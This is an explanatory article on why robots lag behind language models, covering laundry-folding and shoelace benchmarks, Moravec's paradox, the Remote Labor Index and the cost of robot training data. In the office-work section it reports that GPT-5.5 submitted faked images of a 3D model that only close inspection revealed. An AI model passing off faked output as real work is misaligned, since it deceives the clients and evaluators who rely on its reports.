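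The figure of 60% of human speed looks too high. The robot folded 850 napkins in 24 hours, or one every 102 seconds, which would mean a person needs about a minute per napkin. That seems slow for four folds. The robot's reliability is more impressive, since a 0.6% failure rate means only about five bad napkins in a day.

Epoch AI reports that Dyna's robots then folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, 99% of which were accepted for quality. The German technology site heise says that Dyna's robots run for up to 16 hours a day in hotels, laundries and other businesses. A later version of the model folded shirts of different sizes and fabrics at about 40 an hour, though the large deployment was still for towels and napkins.

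Gobano's robot had a similarly uniform job. It handled white towels over an 18-hour shift, with a reported success rate of 99.5%. Gobano's founder, Ziad Khoury, wrote in a post that DeGeurin quotes that the robots "try, fail sometimes, but eventually get there", so the company probably counts a towel as a success even if it took several tries. This is reasonable for a laundry, because the extra tries already show up as lower output.

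### A family's clothes

Clothes at home vary much more. Physical Intelligence reported a 95% success rate for T-shirts and shorts but 75% for harder items such as jeans, according to Epoch AI. Its robot took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans and about twenty times as long to fold a T-shirt that started inside out. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home.

The most detailed test of home folding is in Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026). Sunday is an American company that makes a mobile home robot called Memo, which is controlled by the ACT-2 model. Sunday pretrained the model on recordings of people, then fine-tuned it on a smaller amount of its own data. In July 2026, the company tested it with unfamiliar rooms and clothes, without retraining the model for any of them. Garments started in crumpled piles on a bed or in baskets, and Memo had to retrieve each one, fold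 it and add it to a stack without help.

It succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts, or 99.1%. Sunday's results for each type of garment were as follows. The times cover successful folds only.

| Garment | Attempts | Failures | Median time | Folds with no flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts | 312 | 3 | 2 min 15 s | 69% |
| Shorts | 98 | 0 | 1 min 14 s | 79% |
| Trousers | 85 | 1 | 2 min 4 s | 82% |
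| Long-sleeved tops, thick | 85 | 0 | 2 min 22 s | 78% |
| Long-sleeved tops, thin | 79 | 0 | 2 min 44 s | 68% |
| Leggings | 54 | 2 | 2 min 16 s | 88% |
| Polo shirts | 46 | 0 | 2 min 19 s | 67% |
| Blouses | 19 | 1 | 2 min 13 s | 67% |
| Sleeveless tops | 7 | 0 | 1 min 52 s | 100% |

The median successful fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds, including any time Memo spent correcting its own mistakes. Sunday suggests that blouses were the hardest because light, floppy fabric gives the robot few stable features to grasp and line up. The evidence for this is weak, though, because there were only 19 attempts and one failure.

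Sunday set its grading rules before the test. One person graded each attempt, a second person reviewed the grade, and a lead reviewer settled disagreements. Each fold started with five stars and lost one for each kind of flaw, such as edges more than two inches out of line or a sleeve sticking out. A fold could lose stars and still count as a success. Thirteen successful folds earned only three stars, so requiring at least four would lower the success rate to 97.5%.

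The test covered only items whose folds graders could judge consistently. It left out socks, bras, underwear and accessories, which people usually pair, sort or hang instead of folding. Sunday ran and graded the test itself, but it published videos of the attempts, so outsiders can check the grades. The results are strong evidence that a robot can fold most ordinary tops and trousers in a room it has never seen.

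In autumn 2026, Sunday put its Memo robots in 20 homes chosen from a waiting list. The Chinese journalist Zhou (2026) reports the company's results in *Nearly 2,000 Garments Folded!* Over several weeks, the robots carried out 121 folding jobs with 1,860 garments and had no hardware failures. Household members used an app to tell them how to sort more than 20 types of clothing into four piles. Sunday says it did not retrain the model for each home, although it updated the robots' software about once a week.

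The company's headline figure is that 99.8% of Memo's working time needed no teleoperation. This shows that people rarely stepped in, but it is not a success rate, because a robot could fold every shirt badly without help and score 100%. At July's average of 2 minutes 19 seconds per garment, 1,860 garments would take about 72 hours, and 0.2% of that is less than nine minutes. Zhou says the average intervention lasted just under three minutes. That suggests roughly three interventions in 121 jobs, if Memo worked at the same speed as in July.

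A typical job of about 15 garments would have taken about 36 minutes at that speed. A dry-cleaning company quoted by Michigan Public estimated that a person needs 20 minutes to fold an average load.

Before the trial, Sunday had spent more than 4,400 hours testing Memo on over 2,000 garments and had tested each finished robot's hardware for 50 hours. During the trial, the robots carried lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to collect data for a future version that will rely on cameras alone.

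### The rest of the laundry

Folding is only one part of doing laundry. In October 2026, Fung wrote in The Conversation that no robot could yet reliably do the whole job, from carrying the basket and sorting clothes for different washes to hanging, folding and ironing them. Memo sorts clothes into four piles, but only after they have been washed. Sorting them for the wash is a different problem, which may require reading a care label or noticing a red sock among the white shirts.

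Some companies say their robots can do more of these steps. ABC News' *Meet Taku* (2026) describes a robot that, according to its maker, loads washing machines and folds towels. PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026) reports that Weave Robotics began taking orders in July for Isaac 1, a robot designed to sort laundry, make beds and tidy rooms. In November a Chinese company announced a system that handles the full hotel laundry cycle, starting with collecting the baskets, according to Al Bayan's *Robot Completes Hotel Laundry Task in 18 Seconds* (2026). The 18 seconds in the title can't include washing the clothes. None of these announcements is comparable to Sunday's test, which counted every attempt under fixed rules.

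Zhao and colleagues used 8,658 demonstrations to train a robot to hang up a shirt. The robot had to flatten the shirt, take a hanger from a rack and work both ends of it into the collar before hanging the shirt up. It succeeded in 75% of attempts when the shirt started flat and in the middle of the table, and in 70% when the shirt started crumpled or turned.

Other steps prepare clothes for washing or folding. Physical Intelligence's robot could fold a shirt only if someone had already buttoned it. Sunday has shown Memo fastening zips and turning trousers inside out, but has not yet tested either to the standard it set for folding. To put clothes away, a robot also has to carry a stack without upsetting it, open a drawer and find room inside. Sunday's folding test ended before this stage, with the clothes stacked on the bed.

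### Threading a shoe and tying a bow

Headlines often confuse threading a lace through the eyelets with tying the ends in a bow, perhaps because "lacing a shoe" can mean either. The robot in *GR-RL* (2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance, threaded laces in 83.3% of attempts but did not tie them. When it grasped the lace too far from the end, it put the lace down on the shoe and picked it up again closer to the tip. When the shoe was lying at an angle, it straightened the shoe first.

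Threading a lace requires more precise aim than most of tying, because the tip has to enter a small hole. But the robot can put the lace down and try again, and a lace that is already through an eyelet usually stays there, whereas a half-finished bow can fall apart as soon as the robot lets go. Cloth on a bed, like a threaded lace, stays roughly where the robot leaves it, which is probably one reason folding became reliable first.

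As far as Zhao and colleagues knew, their ALOHA Unleashed system was the first robotic system to tie a bow in a real shoelace using a single learned policy that went directly from camera images to movements. Over eight months, they collected more than 26,000 demonstrations of five tasks, including 5,133 of the shoelace task, using ten robots in two buildings. The policy relied on camera images and the robot's joint positions, without force measurements.

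The researchers tested one policy from two kinds of starting position, with 20 attempts at each and a limit of 80 seconds per attempt. In the easier version, the shoe was in the middle of the table with its laces stretched outward, and the robot tied a bow in 14 attempts (70%). In the harder version, the shoe could be turned up to 45 degrees either way and the laces could lie in any arrangement, and the robot tied a bow in eight attempts (40%).

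Because these samples are small, the true success rate could, by a standard calculation, be from about 46% to 88% in the easier version and from 19% to 64% in the harder one. But the drop between the two versions fits a pattern in the shirt-hanging task. When the team used half of the demonstrations, a smaller version of the policy still hung 85% of the shirts that started flat, but its success with crumpled shirts fell from 70% to 20%. The policy seems to need much of the data to learn how to deal with untidy starts.

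The 40 attempts at tying a bow are also far fewer than Sunday's 785 attempts at folding. Nobody seems to have published a comparable shoelace test, with hundreds of attempts on unfamiliar shoes.

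## Did evolution hide the difficulty, or is the comparison misleading?

Adults tie their shoes without thinking, which makes a robot's failures look surprising. Moravec thought this reaction was a poor guide to how hard a task is. In the 1970s he worked on the Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a television camera. Moravec (1984) recalls in *Robots That Rove* that its computer needed about 15 minutes to plan each metre of travel, so crossing a large room took about five hours.

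Programs that only had to reason did much better than robots that had to see and handle objects. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) compares early programs for logic, geometry and calculus to first-year university students, while the best robot arms took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. By 1991 his university had desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

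### Moravec's argument

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that natural selection shaped large parts of the brain for seeing and moving because animals had depended on these skills to survive for hundreds of millions of years. He called abstract thought, which may be less than 100,000 years old, "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and believed it works only because much older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes the main passage and disputes it in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*.

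People overlook their skill at seeing and moving because nearly everyone has it, while they admire chess champions because most people play chess badly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) makes this point and adds that playing chess far better than people is not a hard problem for a computer.

Moravec supported this with a calculation about arithmetic. In 1984 an ordinary computer could add a million large numbers a second, more than a million times faster than a person. He estimated that one hundred-millionth of the brain's neurons, rewired as an adding circuit, could do 1,000 sums a second, so a whole brain wired this way could do 100 billion, 100,000 times as many as the computer. On this view, people are slow at sums because their brains are badly organized for arithmetic, but a machine that sees has to match something close to the brain's full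 power because the brain is well organized for seeing.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimates the brain's computing power from that of the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or 1 billion, instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion instructions a second. Moravec expected home computers to reach that speed before 2030.

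His argument implies that if a skill runs without awareness, people can't say how they do it, a problem sometimes called Polanyi's paradox after the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Someone who ties a bow every morning may not know which finger holds the half knot closed. Programmers therefore can't turn the skill into rules, and nobody can write it down for a language model to read, whereas mathematicians write out their steps as part of their job.

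### Does the age of a skill predict how hard it is for machines?

If skills that evolved earlier were always harder for machines, vision would be among the last they learned. The ages below are rough, and the one for speech is especially uncertain.

| Skill | Evolutionary age | Progress in machines |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Over 500 million years | Object recognition improved sharply in 2012–13 |
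| Walking on land | Over 350 million years | Some humanoid robots outrun people |
| Grasping with hands | Over 50 million years | Robots still tie laces unreliably |
| Speech | Probably over 100,000 years | Dictation programs for home computers were on sale by 1998 |
| Written mathematics | A few thousand years | Language models reached gold-medal scores at the olympiad in 2025 |

Vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Narayanan notes that people stopped using it after neural networks became much better at recognizing objects, more than a decade before language models won olympiad golds. The main ideas behind those networks date from the 1980s, before *Mind Children*, but researchers lacked the graphics chips to run them at scale. Machines have still learned only part of this ancient skill. A robot folding a shirt, for example, has to work out where a hidden sleeve is as well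 as recognize the shirt.

Speech is a weaker test because it combines an old sense, hearing, with a recent ability, language. In 1992 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated Sphinx II, which could recognize several thousand words from any English speaker. Moravec says it learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers.

Walking fits the theory least well. Animals walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands, so if evolutionary age alone determined difficulty, walking should be harder for robots than using their hands. Yet robots learned to walk and run well before they could tie laces. Epoch AI mentions a humanoid that walked for several hours through snow at −47°C.

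In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power was slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were mountain peaks. Machines mastered chess and proofs before hand-eye coordination, as he expected. But the abilities he placed on the peaks have turned out to differ greatly in difficulty. Robots can sprint and chatbots can hold a fluent conversation, which is at least part of social interaction, but robots still struggle to tie shoelaces.

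Lack of computing power can't be the whole explanation for robots' slow progress, although the breakthrough in vision did have to wait for suitable chips. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, puts the brain's speed at between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, and compares this to a single NVIDIA H100, a type of chip that has been on sale for years. Moravec's own estimate is at the bottom of that range. His dates for robots were also much too early. In 1991 he expected the first general-purpose robots between 2000 and 2010, and thought some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals.

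### A revised evolutionary argument

Erdil tries to repair the theory by adding a second condition. A skill should be hard for machines if it is old and doing it better gave animals a large advantage. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil argues that being a good communicator helps little when the rest of the species communicates badly, so natural selection did not improve this skill much.

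He also points out that DNA can't contain the brain's detailed settings, although Moravec's line about a billion years of experience "encoded" in the brain is easily misread that way. Human DNA holds less than a gigabyte of information, while recording the strength of each of the brain's about 100 trillion connections with a single byte would take 100,000 gigabytes. DNA can specify how the brain is laid out, how it learns and some basic instincts, but a person has to learn the rest. This seems right for hands, since children take years to become good with them. The most defensible version of Moravec's claim is that people inherit a very good system for learning to move and handle things.

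Erdil's second condition is weak because nobody can easily measure how strongly natural selection acted on a skill. If a machine learns an old skill quickly, a defender can always say that selection for that skill was weak. Erdil suggests estimating this from the gap between ordinary and outstanding performers with the same amount of training. He reasons that people should differ little where evolution has pushed everyone close to a limit. For example, a top mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, while nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as another person's.

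On this basis, Erdil predicted in December 2024 that machines would take over mathematical reasoning and software engineering relatively early, and the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons later. Developments in mathematics and software since then have supported his prediction. But AlphaProof had already reached a silver-medal score five months before he wrote, and software engineers had published vast amounts of code for models to learn from, so a theory based only on data would have led to much the same forecast.

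In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) applied the theory more broadly. Three AI models used written descriptions to rate over 19,000 tasks from American jobs on four factors, including how much people vary in performance and how much of the skill is hard to put into words. Management, science and engineering came out as the most open to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least. These results show what the theory implies about jobs, but they don't test whether machines can do them.

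Half of Moravec's corollary has failed. Nobody can write out complete rules for recognizing a cat, but neural networks learned to recognize cats from example pictures. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* cites a 2013 forecast by Frey and Osborne that automation would depend on programmers planning for every contingency, a requirement that machine learning removed.

The other half still matters in a modified form, because a machine can learn a skill that nobody can describe but needs examples or practice to do so. People had taken millions of photographs of cats for their own reasons, but they had no similar reason to record how hard their fingers pull on a lace. Physical Intelligence therefore attributes the paradox largely to a shortage of data.

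### Which tasks people notice

Narayanan's more basic objection is that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would involve rating each task in a broad sample by how hard it is for people and for AI, then plotting the two ratings against each other. Supporters argue instead from examples that he thinks are badly unrepresentative.

Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe or judging how bright a picture is. Programmers solve thousands of these, and nobody remarks on it. Others are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or reading undeciphered scripts, and they rarely come up because researchers make so little progress on them. Researchers work on football (soccer) because people play it easily, which proves that it is possible, but it is still hard for machines. Web search attracts investment because computers do it easily and people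 can't.

A made-up example shows how much this could distort the picture. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 that both people and machines find easy, 100 that both find hard, 100 that only people find easy, and 100 that only machines find easy. Across all 400, the two kinds of difficulty are uncorrelated. Now suppose researchers discuss 90 of every 100 tasks on which people and machines differ, but only 10 of every 100 on which they agree. The discussed tasks would include 100 that people find easy, and machines would find 90 of those hard. The correlation among the discussed tasks would be −0.8, so the paradox would look like a general rule even though it doesn't hold across the full set.

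Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what AI researchers find worth working on and can't be used to predict what machines will learn next. He thinks it has encouraged both alarm about superhuman reasoning and false comfort about robots, because a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as it did in vision. An earlier forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes a similar case but keeps Moravec's modest lesson that tasks that are easy for people aren't necessarily easy for computers.

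One reader of that post suggested that difficulty may have many separate scales, and that the range from "easy" to "very hard" for a person may cover only a small part of each. For example, keeping track of three symbols in your head is easy and keeping track of thirty is very hard, but the difference is tiny for a computer. This fits what has happened in both mathematics and robotics. Language models could do school problems before olympiad problems, and olympiad problems before research. Robots folded towels reliably before they folded mixed clothing, and they still struggle with laces. Within each field, the order of difficulty has been roughly the same for machines as for people. The puzzle is why machines have got so much further in mathematics than in robotics.

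Selective attention is a good reason to doubt a general rule about everything people find easy, but it doesn't answer that question, because the gap between olympiad problems and shoelaces would exist even if nobody had pointed it out. Narayanan's doubts about reasoning also look weaker than they did in January 2026, when he wrote that AI reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved". Later that year, AI systems settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. He could reply that mathematics is not open-ended in his sense, because the rules of proof are fixed.

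### Closed tasks and open ones

That reply rests on Narayanan's alternative to the paradox, which divides tasks into closed and open ones. A closed task, such as chess or an olympiad problem, has fixed rules and a description that includes everything that matters. An open task may depend on something nobody thought to mention, as legal work and housework often do.

Narayanan argues that Moravec misjudged early AI on this point. Moravec admired STRIPS, a planning program from around 1970 for a robot called Shakey. In its best-known demonstration, Shakey had to push a block off a platform, and STRIPS produced a plan to push a ramp into place and drive up it first. But Shakey's surroundings contained only clean walls and a few large, smooth blocks, and similar programs failed in messier places. Narayanan takes this to mean that computers of the time had mastered small closed worlds, not reasoning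 in general.

Moravec imagined telling a robot to fetch a cup from behind the third door along a corridor. The second door has garish posters on it and the light is poor, so the robot doesn't recognize it as a door. It goes through the fourth door instead of the third and ends up at the top of a staircase. He contrasted this robot with an assembly-line arm, which meets nearly the same conditions every time and so does better with specialized methods.

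Many popular examples fit both explanations. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that no existing system can make an omelette in an unfamiliar kitchen, including cracking and separating the egg. That task is both physical and open, so either explanation could account for the failure. Physical tasks in closed settings and open tasks that need no body provide better evidence.

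### Robots in controlled and uncontrolled places

For physical tasks, the broadest evidence is Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, which placed 14 robot tasks at five stages of development.

| Stage | Industrial | Household | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture | Cooking simple meals | |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects | Watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | |
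| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages | Folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | |
| Pilot deployment | | | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Picking warehouse items | | Working underwater |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least pilot use, but only one of the other 11 had. Laundry has probably moved up since February, given Sunday's trial in 20 homes.

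Warehouse picking is the most informative entry because it is physical work that needs hands or something like them. Amazon's Vulcan robot handles items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. Roboticists told Epoch AI that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. Unlike a robot in a kitchen, Vulcan works in an area that Amazon keeps people out of, and it calls for human help when it can't handle an item.

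Plugging in cables gives a closer comparison. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids insert connectors on floppy cables into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. Epoch AI found no robot that had attempted to connect all the cables inside an ordinary PC case. Part of the difference is the cramped space inside the case, but the factory task is also easier because it repeats the same connection, as we would expect from the closed-versus-open view.

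Navigation is harder to fit into this view, because autonomous navigation also works in open surroundings such as city streets and Mars. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so NASA's Ingenuity helicopter made its 72 flights there without a pilot. Epoch AI therefore concludes that autonomy works where the surroundings are controlled *or* forgiving. Flying, like crossing a room, tolerates small errors of position. The amendment is sensible, but it partly restores the contrast between mind and body, since handling objects is unforgiving largely because it requires precise contact.

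### Office work without a body

The Remote Labor Index is the most useful test of open tasks for language models. According to Xinzhiyuan's *The Big AI Work Ranking* (2026), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. A typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human reviewers compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if a reasonable client would accept it.

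The best agent's pass rate rose from 2.5% of projects in October 2025 to 16.1% by July 2026. Some of that rise came from improvements to the system around the model, including a second agent that checked the work like a demanding client and sent it back for corrections. In November, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of its nearest rivals in the company's table.

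So the best model still failed most of these projects in the same year that AI systems earned full marks at the olympiad. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap with six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models met the standard the organization sets for its employees, so a task can be hard for AI even when there is no body to control.

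Still, many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, drawings or video, so an AI model may fail because it interprets visual material poorly rather than because the brief is open-ended. The projects are also hard to grade. In one, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of a 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Automatic graders overrated GPT-5.5's work almost threefold. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months also suggests that AI models can gradually overcome the difficulty of open-ended work.

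### What the closed-versus-open view leaves unexplained

A task can remain hard for a robot even in a controlled setting. With the shoe and laces neatly laid out, Google DeepMind's robot still failed to tie a bow in six of 20 attempts. An olympiad problem is also self-contained, but a language model doesn't have to handle physical objects to solve it. Zador and colleagues list the difficulties that physical action adds, all of which apply even to a lace on a tidy table: continuous control in real time, incomplete and noisy sensing, mistakes with physical consequences, and no chance to reset.

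The distinction also doesn't explain why people and animals cope so well with open settings. Insects fly through gusty air with brains that Moravec estimated at no more than about a million cells. A child who has learned to tie one pair of shoes can usually manage another, whereas the DeepMind robot learned the task from thousands of demonstrations. Erdil argues that the brain must learn more efficiently than current AI, because leading models already use more data than a person meets in a lifetime. That comparison works for language models but is less convincing for robots, because a child has spent years grasping, pulling and dropping things before first trying to tie a bow.

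## The view that robots lack data

Many roboticists think robots struggle mainly because they lack a child's years of handling things, and because nobody has recorded enough of that experience for them to learn from. Language models learned from books, web pages and code that, as *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out, people had already written for their own purposes. Developers still pay to select and clean this text. A robot needs records of what it sensed, how it moved, what it touched and what happened next, including slips and recoveries. Somebody has to run a robot or a simulator to produce those records.

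The web has a lot of information about housework, but mostly what people can say or show. Physical Intelligence gives the example of cleaning a greasy pan. Nobody posts detailed instructions for moving your arm while scrubbing, because readers already know how and writers couldn't explain it. A video shows the scrubbing, but not how hard the hand presses or exactly how each joint moves. The company therefore attributes Moravec's paradox to sparse data.

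The best evidence for this view comes from the chores that Holson proposed for robots. After fine-tuning on new recordings of each chore, Physical Intelligence's robot model succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. The researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but not from robots. It never completed a chore, and on average it got 9% of the way through, against 72% for the robot model. Physical Intelligence has a commercial interest in this approach, but generous grading could hardly explain such a large difference. Knowledge from the web is clearly not enough by itself, though the test does not show how many hours of robot data would be enough.

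### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, published the best-known figure for the shortage in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025). He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the training data of a large vision-language model, while the largest robot dataset he knew of came to about one year. He credits the comparison to a 2024 post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

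Goldberg gives his inputs in A3's *Ken Goldberg* (2025), a podcast interview. He took Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and put its training data at 1.2 billion hours of reading. According to Willison (2024), Alibaba trained Qwen 2.5, the current version when Black wrote his post, on 18 trillion tokens. Together, these figures imply a reading speed:

18 trillion tokens ÷ 1.2 billion hours = 15,000 tokens an hour, or 250 a minute

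An English token averages about three-quarters of a word, so this is roughly 190 words a minute, a reasonable speed for an adult. For a reader who never sleeps, the total is

1.2 billion hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 137,000 years

Goldberg gets 120,000 years because he counts 10,000 hours of robot recordings as one year, although they last nearly 14 months. In his editorial, he rounds this down to 100,000.

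Goldberg says a book takes two hours to read, but at 250 tokens a minute, a person would read only about 22,000 words in that time. If people could read an 80,000-word book in two hours, the total would fall below 40,000 years. Using newer models would raise the total. *Slowdown After 2028* gives 36 trillion tokens for Qwen 3, which would double the reading time. With any of these corrections, the total would still be far more than one year.

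The robot side has changed more. The table gives the size of several collections in years of continuous recording and compares each with Qwen's 1.2 billion hours. The figure for LingBot-VLA, a robot model, comes from *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Those for Open X-Embodiment (a dataset pooled by many laboratories), π0 and Ambi Robotics come from *PRIME-1*, by Satish, Mahler and Goldberg. Ambi, which Goldberg co-founded, makes parcel-sorting machines. Generalist, a robotics startup, gathered its data largely from people wearing recording devices.

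| Collection | Hours | Years | Hours of reading per hour recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open X-Embodiment | 4,000 | 0.5 | 300,000 |
| Physical Intelligence, for π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 120,000 |
| LingBot-VLA | 20,000 | 2.3 | 60,000 |
| Ambi Robotics, all machines | 200,000 | 23 | 6,000 |
| Generalist | 500,000 | 57 | 2,400 |

*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates that Open X-Embodiment, the smallest collection, has about 1/200,000 as many tokens as the text used to train a large language model. This gap is similar to the one measured in hours.

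Goldberg's least convincing step is to project from one year of data to a wait of 100,000 years, because this assumes that collection never speeds up. Around 2023 the largest datasets in robot research held a few tens of hours, according to IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics*. Physical Intelligence then recorded about 10,000 hours of successful attempts in six months, one of its researchers said in a 2025 talk for AI Engineer. Goldberg himself calls the comparison "somewhat naive" in the A3 interview and says he uses it only to put things in perspective.

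### Is reading time a fair measure?

Google DeepMind's ALOHA 2 arms record 50 movements a second, with 14 numbers per movement. That is about 2.5 million numbers an hour, not counting video, compared with 15,000 tokens for an hour of reading. If each number counted as a token, Qwen would have only about 700 times as much data as π0, instead of 120,000 times as much when measured in hours. But most of the numbers are almost the same as those from a fiftieth of a second earlier, so a model learns little from each one.

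The roboticist Chris Paxton tries to allow for this repetition in It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* He counts one useful token per video frame, at ten frames a second, and aims for the 2 trillion tokens behind Llama 2, an older language model from Meta. One robot would need about 6,300 years of continuous recording. Paxton raises this to 70,000 years to cover idle time and wasted recordings, then brings it down again:

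70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for video of people = 0.7 years

He thinks the fleet would probably cost about a billion dollars. The same method gives about six years if the target is Qwen's 18 trillion tokens.

Dividing by 1,000 robots is sound, provided they do different things in different places. The two factors of ten, for simulation and human video, are much less well supported, because Paxton based them on the proportions in which researchers mixed data for particular experiments. A team that adds ten hours of simulation to each real hour hasn't shown that the simulation was as useful as ten real hours. Paxton also admits that the benefits of simulation and human video may overlap, and that robots may need far more real data if contact between gripper and object turns out to be the hard part.

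Totals in hours can also combine very different things. *RoboHarness* (2026) adds up 6,369 hours of training data for one robot model, including 1,442 hours of video that people filmed from their own viewpoint. Ambi's hours all come from machines that sort parcels. When its researchers trained a model to judge depth from pairs of camera images, more parcel images steadily reduced its errors. Its error was 23% higher when they pretrained it on public images of other scenes instead. If the choice of scenes matters this much for judging the depth of a parcel, 23 years of parcel-sorting data would probably do little to help a robot tie shoelaces.

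### How much data does a robot need?

Goldberg thinks robots may need even more data than language models. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes text as a single line of words drawn from a working vocabulary of about 20,000. A hand with fingers can move in about 20 independent ways, and each one multiplies the number of possible positions.

This argument is weaker than it seems because it counts possibilities, when what matters is how much regularity a model can find. If each of 20 joints had ten settings, a hand would have 10²⁰ possible positions, but 20,000 words can form more than 10²¹ five-word strings. Language models can still learn because very few of those strings make sense, and useful hand movements are also a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

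People learn language from far fewer words than language models do. Educating Silicon's *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (2024) estimates that a person hears and reads 100 to 200 million words by age 20, roughly a hundred-thousandth of Qwen's training text. *The sample efficiency black hole* adds that a person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. So the amount of data required depends heavily on the learner.

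Children get a great deal of data that isn't words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. But a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had only about 17,500 hours of experience by age four, which is less than LingBot-VLA learned from. Either the recordings leave out something important in the child's experience, or the model learns less from each hour, or both. In any of these cases, more of the same recordings would not be the most efficient remedy.

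Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, has a much smaller target than Goldberg. Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* reports that he thinks robots need 10 to 100 times as much data as they have now, and puts the upper end at about 1 million hours. That is 114 years of recordings, or 1/1,200 of Qwen's reading time. Generalist's collection would already be half that size if recordings of people count in full.

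Counting ordinary web video makes an even bigger difference. Goldberg writes in the editorial that YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, which would close a large part of the gap. Wing estimates that users add about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, of video every year, so the true total is probably much higher. At that rate, four years of uploads would equal the time a person would need to read all of Qwen's training text.

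But most of those videos don't show people handling things, and none includes the commands a robot would need to copy the movements. A program would have to work out the fingers' positions in three dimensions from a flat picture, then adapt the movements to a robot with differently shaped hands. Goldberg doubts that software will soon do this accurately enough. If he is wrong, the shortage is much less severe than his comparison suggests.

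### Four sources and their costs

Teleoperation produces the recordings that fit a robot best, because they pair the camera images with the exact movements of the robot's own joints. But these recordings are slow to make. Goldberg complains in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of work produces only eight hours of data. Potter (2026) writes in *How to Train Your Robot* that only a fraction of the recordings end up being useful. He adds that operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, so their demonstrations of delicate work tend to be clumsy. The work is also monotonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

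The equipment has become much cheaper. Paxton notes in It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that a four-armed ALOHA kit on a mobile base costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single arm when he was a graduate student. Labour is a larger problem, even in China, which had more than 50 robot data centres open or planned by the end of 2025, according to Gasgoo's *The "Data Thirst" of Embodied Intelligence, Is There a Solution?*

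Inside CM's *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives the going rate in China for an hour of recorded movement as 500 to 1,000 yuan (about $75 to $150). Operators earn 21 to 26 yuan an hour. Yet the labour behind each recorded hour costs 265 to 2,244 yuan, according to disclosures by AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker. If operators' wages account for all of that, each recorded hour takes at least ten hours of work.

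The cost of closing the gap is more informative than the figure of 100,000 years. At these prices, Levine's million hours would cost about $75 million to $150 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. Matching Qwen's 1.2 billion hours would cost $90 billion to $180 billion. Teleoperation could therefore supply enough data if Levine is right about how much robots need, but probably not if Goldberg is.

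Simulation is far cheaper per hour because a computer can run many copies of a robot at once without a person at the controls. It works well for flying, walking and backflips but much less well for handling objects, where small errors in the simulated friction or contact can ruin a grasp. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

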